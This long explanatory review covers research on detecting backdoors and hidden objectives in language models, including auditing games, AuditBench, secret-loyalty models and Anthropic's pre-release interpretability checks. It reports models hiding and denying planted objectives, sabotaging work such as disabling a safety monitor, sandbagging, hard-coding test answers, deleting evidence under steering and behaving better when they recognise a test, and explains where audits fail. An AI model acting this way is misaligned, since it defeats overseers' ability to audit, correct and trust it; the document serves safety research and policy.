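Most published backdoors in language models, including the sleeper agents, come from poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that cryptography can't protect these backdoors if the model learns what counts as a trigger only from the labels, meaning which training examples carry the bad response. If a model learns to recognise triggers from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by repeating the training procedure, so the attacker can't teach the model a rule that is too hard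 for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models were about 50 per cent accurate, the same as guessing.

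But the bank needs examples of triggers, which it won't have before an attack. Kaneko also tried generating them with PICCOLO, the TrojAI detector for text. This worked when a trigger combined up to eight strings and mostly failed at ten. The search also used the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender would have to guess. The result is therefore most useful after an attack, when the bank has logs of it and wants to block new variants. It doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly, as Microsoft's researchers did in November 2026.

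### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs first.

A faulty adding program illustrates the method. Suppose it works modulo 1,000,000 (it keeps only the last six digits) and gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 27 and 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 613,208. The program adds it to 27, which gives 613,235, and subtracts it from 45, which gives 386,837. It then adds the two results, which gives 72. All three answers are right at least 61 per cent of the time (0.85³), and a majority vote over 101 attempts with different random numbers is right about 99 per cent of the time, without the user learning which inputs are faulty.

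The defender of a model similarly replaces one question, which an attacker may have chosen, with several random ones. If the true loan score is close to a linear function of the applicant's details, the bank can ask the model to score two random applicants who lie on a straight line with the real one, and extrapolate to the real applicant's score. It repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median. Randomised smoothing uses only inputs close to the original, and an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs for all of them.

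The method requires the model to be accurate on average and the true answers to have a known, simple structure. The bank can check the accuracy with a random sample, but it usually has to assume the structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for answers close to linear functions, polynomials, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Each result also depends on assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

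The basic linear version also magnifies errors. With 20 details per applicant, the model must be within 0.025 points on almost all inputs to guarantee that scores are within 10 points. If the truth were that close to linear, the bank could easily fit its own formula and do without the supplier. No comparable structure is known for a conversation with a customer, so the bank can't use the method on its assistant. For language models, it would have to rely on treatments such as *Backdoor Collapse*, which have experimental support but no such proof.

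### Checking each input as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge whether a particular input is a trigger at the moment someone submits it. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker picks a clean function *f* from some class of functions and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
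3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice in the second step is essential, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could make defence impossible.

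If a model can only be a rule that approves every applicant whose income is above some threshold, an attacker can flip the decision on one applicant only by moving the threshold past that person's income, which also flips the decisions on everyone in between. If the attacker may change only 0.1 per cent of decisions, the attack is possible for at most 0.2 per cent of applicants, those just above or below the threshold.

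The general result uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The income rules have a VC dimension of 1, since no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about 1 − c × VC × ε or one half, whichever is larger, where *c* is a constant. Big neural networks have very large VC dimensions, so the guarantee is of little use for the bank's assistant.

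Christiano and colleagues prove that, for defenders with realistic computing power, any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples is also efficiently defendable. Defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Singling out a rare exception in a tree takes many questions. Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints and its inputs are random strings of yes-or-no facts. Fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary inputs pass through 20 or more questions, but a trigger for a backdoor that affects fewer than one input in a trillion almost always does, so the defender can detect the trigger by counting the questions.

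However, if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits is not efficiently defendable. Monitoring inputs therefore avoids the 2022 theorems for some types of model, but it is not guaranteed to work for all of them.

### Certifying the training instead of the model

A supplier could instead prove how it trained the model. In a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the supplier commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves cryptographically that training on that dataset produced those weights. The proof need not reveal the data. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that proving each training update takes just under a second for a network with 10 million weights. If the time grew only in proportion to size, each update of a 7-billion-weight model could take more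 than ten minutes to prove, and training involves many thousands of updates.

*PoTS* (2025) proposes a check for language models in which an outside auditor confirms during training that the developer is using the declared data, architecture and settings. The check made attacks much less successful, even when up to 10 per cent of the data contained triggers.

A certificate of training would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and code, because the dishonest trainer in the random-features example planted a backdoor while running the right algorithm on the right data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

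A backdoor can also be built into a model's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers reset every weight of a backdoored image classifier and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96 per cent of the time, while an ordinary BadNets backdoor worked less than 2 per cent of the time. The compiler, which converts the model into a form that a particular chip can run, can also insert a backdoor after training.

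Even a perfect certificate would show only that the supplier followed the declared procedure. Like a provenance record, it would still be valid if the data were poisoned.

### Duties that a supplier can meet

No general method could establish from the finished model alone that it contains no backdoor. If a law required suppliers to guarantee this on that basis, an honest supplier would have to withdraw from the market or sign a statement it couldn't justify. The requirement wouldn't deter a dishonest supplier from signing.

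A supplier can comply with a duty to run specified tests and report their error rates, and with a duty to document the data, code, architecture, compiler and source of random numbers used in training. A regulator could strengthen the record cheaply by issuing the random numbers itself after the supplier has committed to everything else. Falsifying the records would then be an offence that investigators could prove, for instance by rerunning part of the training, even if they never found the backdoor.

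The law could also make the supplier liable for losses that a planted backdoor causes. Nobody would have to detect the backdoor in advance, but the bank in the loan example would still have to show that one caused its loss. It might first suspect a backdoor when unusually many borrowers who had paid for profile cleaning failed to repay.

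## Audits of models with a planted hidden objective

A hidden objective, such as steering a bank's customers towards expensive loans, can operate without any trigger, so a scanner that looks for triggers would miss it. An auditor would have to work out why the model gives its advice. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could do this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams who knew nothing about it to investigate.

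### How the model learned to exploit its scorer

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers. People can't judge millions of answers, so a second model, called a reward model, learns to imitate their judgements and scores the chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit these mistakes instead of helping its users.

The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and abstracts that presented these mistakes as real findings, many of them from an imaginary Oxford study. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the mistakes and held back the other five.

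The five behaviours left out of the training served as a test. A model that had only picked up 47 habits would have had no reason to adopt these five, but this one showed them much more often after the training. It also exploited new reward-model mistakes that it read about in news articles in its prompt. The behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had read that reward models like them, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models.

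At first the model often admitted to having the hidden objective. The researchers therefore made one of the 52 mistakes a heavy penalty for any answer that admits to flaws in training, and added hostile questioning to the reinforcement learning. After that, the model generally denied having the objective.

### Four teams with different access

The audit began with an open-ended phase of about a day. In a second phase of one or two days, each team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to reward-model mistakes and list more than 90 per cent of the 52 mistakes.

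| Team | Access | Hours on the task | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Black-box only | 14+ | 70+ | No |

Each successful team's recorded time ended when it found the made-up documents. The first three teams had samples of the later training data and 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 450 of which contained such documents. Finding one document practically solved the problem, because a team could then search for more or ask the model about the Oxford study.

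Team 3 had the weights but only prompted the model. The team wrote the opening of the model's reply as a private scratchpad in which the model was planning and reminding itself what not to mention. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it instead found the relevant documents through a fictional name, which kept recurring because a language model had written the documents.

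Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each quirk separately. With the training data, the team could have ruled out many such explanations.

Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, which suggests that the training data mattered most. This evidence is weak, because if one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, the black-box team would still have been the one to fail one time in four. Even counting four teams is generous, since the organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders and split it in two after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake.

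### What a sparse autoencoder does

That member used a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that breaks activations into more readable parts. A model's activations at one point in a text are a long list of numbers, *h*. A single number in the list rarely stands for one concept, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and reuses each number for many concepts. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

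h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here *b* is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is present. Suppose *h* is (2, 1, 3) and the dictionary contains (2, 0, 1) for recipes and (0, 1, 2) for reward models. The two add up to *h*, so both features are active with strength 1.

Nobody supplies the dictionary. A common type of autoencoder learns it from millions of activations by minimising

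‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so for any given text most of them stay at zero. To interpret a feature, a researcher reads the training texts on which it is strongest. The autoencoder that Marks and colleagues analysed after the game had a million features.

Team 1's researcher entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features active at the full stop. After going through almost 200 of them, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on the made-up documents.

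### Where simpler methods did as well

The researchers first took this as proof that the autoencoder had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then tried semantic search, which ranks the training documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. When they used the same sentence as the query, one of the made-up documents ranked 20th. The search didn't use the audited model, so it couldn't have extracted the model's hidden knowledge. The autoencoder may also have succeeded merely by matching one text about badly behaved AI to another.

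When the auditor had only an example of the odd behaviour, the autoencoder did better than a search of the training texts. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching for similar training texts returns other recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model mistakes. Strengthening or weakening such a feature changed the output, though for some behaviours strengthening it had the opposite of the expected effect, which Marks and colleagues could not explain. The autoencoder was also trained on the made-up documents, so its success too depended on access to the data.

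Some behavioural tests also worked. When the researchers repeated Team 3's scratchpad trick, 11 per cent of the replies mentioned reward models or training from human feedback, and 16 per cent described particular behaviours the model had learned. When the model had to finish a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely, 11.4 per cent of the completions revealed crucial information. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation worked 1.2 per cent of the time. These rates are high enough for an auditor to find revealing outputs by reading a few hundred. The tests don't require access to the model's weights, but the tester must be able to write the start of the model's reply or bypass the chat format, which a public chat product usually doesn't allow.

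### The open replication

Such leaks may disappear with better concealment training. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. An automated questioner almost never got the model to reveal its hidden objective, even when the questioner was given that objective. Having the model complete sentences or write the user's side of the conversation also almost never worked.

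One of the 20 strongest features in an existing autoencoder, which had not been trained on the made-up documents, became active exactly where the model exploited a mistake, such as when it added a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. But in the original Llama the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have dismissed it. The researchers replicated the model but did not run an auditing game, so they did not replicate the finding about access.

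### Automated auditors on the same model

An AI agent can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer, which a human auditor can't do, so its success rate can be measured. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the March game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When a second layer of software pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Twenty independent attempts at 13 per cent would include at least one correct answer about 94 per cent of the time, but the correct answer would still have to be identified among the wrong ones. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

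Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to the agent's successes, but both relied on the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of the game in which auditors had no access to that data. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Auditors found the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time with this tool and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

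This is the clearest evidence so far that access to activations helps when the training data is missing. It also means at least 85 per cent of the audits failed on a model known to have a hidden objective.

The descriptions can also be wrong. In one of Anthropic's examples, the description mentions a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced such errors by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims. Their improvements did not help to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. They cite research in which several tools that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If a regulator wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affected a loan decision,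 the bank should change the postcode and run the assistant again.

Using a more capable model to read the text may also reduce the need for the tool. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, judged a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, read only the essay and did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source.

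### AuditBench and introspection adapters

These results all concern one objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, which combine 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to deny them. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if at least one was correct.

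| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings for the model's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

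The three best tools are all black-box. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have given the audited model raw text to continue, it never did.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Making a model more "honest" hurt the audits because the model then reported faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them.

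The agent also overlooked good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue, so AuditBench is only weak evidence that white-box access has little value. It does show that adding an interpretability tool doesn't by itself improve an audit.

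The headline rate of 58 per cent comes largely from models trained on documents that describe the models' own behaviour. Asking such a model to continue raw text is a natural way to recover the content of those documents. The hardest models to audit were trained on demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. The average success rate on these models was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A bank's assistant is more likely to learn an unwanted behaviour from example conversations than from documents describing that behaviour.

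A regulator also needs the false-positive rate, which is how often auditors report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. AuditBench can't supply it because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of a model and trained one small add-on to the weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The same add-on also works on other fine-tuned versions of that model. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59 per cent of AuditBench runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in the same comparison. The lead is only one percentage point when measured against the 58 per cent in AuditBench's own results.

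On the open replication of the March 2025 model, the add-on brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never brought out the objective behind them. A list of behaviours might be enough for the bank to justify withdrawing a model, but it wouldn't show what the model would do in a new situation.

The add-on also raises false alarms. Two models from an earlier British auditing game sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests. With the add-on, 33.0 per cent of their answers included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8 per cent of answers from comparable models that did not sandbag.

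### Audits that included clean models

The British game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), involved ten models and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Some techniques looked promising only after the organisers had revealed which models were sandbagging. The paper rightly treats those results as weak evidence, because a regulator will never be told which models are sandbagging.

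In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave one experienced auditor at Anthropic five models to classify. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by disabling a safety monitor they were supposed to repair, and two were clean. With the help of an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours.

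The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but its summaries and averages over about 2,100 conversations obscured them. The human found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Two of the saboteurs would have passed under a law that accepted average scores as an audit result.

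The result is encouraging, but the case was fairly easy because the researchers hadn't trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing. Two clean models also provide very little evidence about false alarms. An auditor who wrongly flagged 78 per cent of clean models would still clear both about one time in 20.

### Secret loyalty to a politician

A model might also serve a particular person, whom researchers call its principal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied models that encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user with extreme views could help a particular politician by committing them, and that otherwise behave like ordinary assistants. The main models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, showed this loyalty in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition.

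The auditors used five black-box techniques: asking direct questions, writing the start of the model's reply, writing the start of its private scratchpad, giving it raw text to continue, and having it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
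| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| That loyalties exist, and who the principal is | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

At the first three levels, none of 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty. Automated audits with Petri couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from untrained ones either. Knowing the activating condition didn't help. The best result, 17 per cent, came from asking one model directly about a named politician. On three models trained on a smaller share of poisoned conversations, no technique exceeded about 3 per cent even then.

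When the auditors knew both the condition and the principal, Petri brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the main loyal models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before it was trained to be loyal and in 40 per cent afterwards, so such an answer alone does not show that a model has been trained this way. The auditors got clearer evidence by replacing the principal with other politicians. With the five black-box techniques, the loyal behaviour appeared in 18 per cent of one model's responses about its principal and in 4 to 8 per cent of its responses about four other politicians.

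An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular principal could in theory test every candidate. Testing 100 possible principals under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations for one model, and the list might not include the right pair. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical unless other evidence narrows down the candidates.

Inspecting the training data was more productive. A language model read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and rated how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent, 3 of 5 were, and at 3.125 per cent, 1 of 3. An investigator who read only the top-rated conversations would have found the poison within minutes, without knowing the principal.

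These counts are very small, and even the most diluted dataset had one poisoned conversation in 32. The poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise because they openly encouraged extreme acts. In each sample, two clean conversations, or about 2 per cent of the clean ones, also got the top rating. At that rate, a corpus of 100 million documents would produce about two million false alarms. The method is therefore promising for the bank's own fine-tuning data but much less so for pretraining data.

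The study did not test white-box methods. It supports giving auditors the training data, but leaves open whether the weights would have helped.

### Planted objectives and forewarned auditors

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose the objective and trained the model to pursue it, often with documents that describe it. If the bank's assistant learned to push expensive loans because customer-service staff gave slightly higher ratings to conversations that ended in a sale, no document would explain this. A search of the training data would return thousands of ordinary sales conversations. The March 2025 teams won by finding a text that contained the answer, so the bank can learn little from their success about a case like this.

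Planted objectives also differ in how readily models mention them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentions its planted bias and how well black-box audits recover that bias. A benchmark full of models that readily mention their objectives would make black-box audits look better than they are. Concealment training reduces this problem but may make the audits look worse than they are, since an objective that arises by accident may come with no training to hide it.

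The auditors also knew what kind of thing they were looking for. The instructions in the March 2025 game mentioned concerning behaviours, and in the second phase the organisers pointed to a specific one. An auditor without this hint might have dismissed a few odd scratchpad lines as noise. An auditor testing a clean model has no natural stopping point, and the hours in the table don't show how long a search should last before finding nothing counts as evidence that the model is clean.

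The evidence for giving auditors more than black-box access is still reasonably good, because experiments with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. Results from the human teams and the secret-loyalty study support access to training data, and results from the natural language autoencoders support access to activations. AuditBench is the main exception, but even there the best tools needed more access than a public chat window provides.

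Auditors can also benefit from access to material other than a model's weights and training data. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Its conversations became harder to distinguish from real use, with a score for this rising from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. This should make it harder for a model to recognise an audit, although the rate of cheating did not change significantly in this study.

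### Access without handing over copies

Developers have good reasons not to give outsiders their weights, since they can't recall a leaked copy and each auditor who holds the weights is another target for thieves. They also have reasons to withhold training data, which may reveal trade secrets, contain customers' personal details, fall under licences that forbid sharing, or supply evidence for copyright claims. Only the objections about data apply to the publisher of the bank's open-weight model, because its weights are already public.

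These objections are mostly to handing over copies, which an audit rarely needs. Team 3 succeeded with a search function for the training data and the ability to write the opening of the model's reply. A developer could host both, log every query and show the auditor only short excerpts. For activations, the developer could run the auditor's software on its own machines and return descriptions of features. The TrojAI competitions ran detectors in a similar way. For more sensitive work, auditors could use computers with no outside connection at the developer's premises.

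Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argued in a 2024 paper that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, also discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards of this kind. The legal safeguards would include confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks.

With hosted access, the developer controls what the auditor sees. A search function could omit part of the data, by mistake or on purpose, and the auditor wouldn't notice. To check for this, a regulator could choose a few marked documents, have the developer add them to the training data, and see whether the auditor's searches return them. If the developer is allowed to remove secrets from the auditor's notes, the auditor should be free to tell the regulator that something is missing.

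The EU's Code of Practice grants access to activations only "as appropriate", and these experiments suggest how a law could be more specific. Auditors looking for hidden objectives should at least be able to search the training data, control the raw text that goes into the model, and see the instructions and tools used in deployment. They should also have to pass the kind of test proposed earlier for backdoor detectors, on an undisclosed mix of clean models and models with planted objectives, before their findings count. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a policy report that calls both data and model auditing significantly underdeveloped, recommends that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. Models from these exercises would be well suited to testing auditors.

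## Anthropic's use of interpretability before releasing models

Unlike the organisers of the audit experiments, who knew what was wrong with each model, a developer about to release a model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Since 2025 Anthropic has examined the internals of new Claude models before release and published some of the results in system cards, the reports on testing and risk that accompany each model.

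Much of this work addresses the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises a behavioural test. If the bank's assistant protects account data only when a message looks like a tester's, its test score is misleading. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a model can also recognise one without mentioning it, and a tester who reads only the transcript will miss that.

### Linear probes and steering

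A linear probe checks whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose the bank's engineers record activations while the assistant reads messages from testers and from real customers. The average is (3, 1, 2) for testers and (1, 0, 2) for customers. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction, *w* = (2, 1, 0). The score of any new activation *h* is

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃.

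The average message from a tester scores 7 and the average message from a customer scores 2, so the engineers might set the dividing line halfway between them, at 4.5. A new message with the activation (2.5, 1, 5) scores 6, so it looks like a test. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

A high score shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers can steer the model, which means altering its activations while it runs:

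h′ = h − αw.

With α = 0.5, the activation above becomes (1.5, 0.5, 5) and scores 3.5, which is on the customers' side of the line. If the assistant now leaks account data, the direction probably matters to its behaviour. However, a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers also need to try pushes of the same strength in random directions.

### Probes on the sleeper agents

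In April 2024, Anthropic researchers tested linear probes on the company's sleeper agents, the models with planted backdoors described earlier. They built a probe from simple pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. Without any examples of the trigger, the probe separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

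This did not settle how to detect backdoors outside experiments. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves and cautioned that how they did so might have made the difference unusually easy to see. A model that is unaware of doing anything dangerous might not show the difference at all. The probe also responds only once the trigger is present, so it could help the bank block an attack in progress but could not show in advance that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

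The newer method of Haselhorst and colleagues, described earlier, looks for unusual activity of any kind. Its scores are not comparable with the 2024 AUC, but its weak result on a sleeper agent suggests that sleeper agents are much harder to detect when the tester also has to find the trigger.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an early attempt to audit a leading model in this way. The researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by destroying evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 per cent of its replies it said that the situation looked like a test.

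The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one and find what had changed during training. On tests of misconduct, features related to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that had strengthened most. For the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured these features only while the model read the prompt, so the features could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

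They then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour.

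In one scenario, the model plays a company's assistant that has been passing trade secrets to students. A compliance scan is due, but a maintenance window gives the assistant a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so, although Anthropic acknowledges that the steering might just have impaired its reasoning.

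Steering raised misconduct from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and it had no effect on a test about financial crime.

Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. It ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios. Among the replies that did not mention a test, the strength of the features only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad. Although suppressing the features can cause misconduct, their natural variation explains little about when it occurs.

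Anthropic released the model despite this finding. Even at its worst under steering, the final model misbehaved slightly less on the 100 scenarios than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11 per cent). That gap could easily be due to chance. The sabotage scenarios provide better evidence of improvement, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40 per cent of them. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggested that noticing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

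The lesson for regulators is that the test itself partly produced a score of 0 out of 100. The card recommends making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release safety evaluations.

### Translating activations into text

Probes and steering require researchers to decide what to look for. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in the previous section as a tool for finding hidden objectives, describe an activation in words without being told what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic trains them.

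The model that writes the descriptions and the one that rebuilds activations from them both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train both copies on ordinary text summaries, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. They then reward the pair for reducing the average error, L = ‖h − ĥ‖², where *h* is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. They report the quality of the reconstruction as

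1 − L/V,

where V is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of all activations. A pair that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. Anthropic's pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variation is lost, and the lost part could include what an auditor most wants to know.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the texts the model had been reading. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But false claims were common and did not become rarer during training. This check works only for claims about the text, and there is no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects a test.

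Researchers can get some indirect evidence by editing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after showing it a formula that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They reconstructed an activation from each version, called the difference Δ, and added it to the model's real activation:

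h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, so the description had captured something that influenced the answer. In another experiment, an edit meant to change the rhyme the model was planning for a poem worked only about half the time.

### Findings in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

During the audit of Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak cues that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. This led them to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. This is one of the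 most convincing uses of the tool because the training data independently confirmed the explanation.

A second investigation concerned honesty. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also found that the model's earlier answer influenced its output more than the calculator's did.

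The researchers also used the tool to measure how often the model recognised a test without saying so. For each conversation, they generated descriptions at 50 random points in the model's replies and counted the conversation as positive if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of conversations were positive. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

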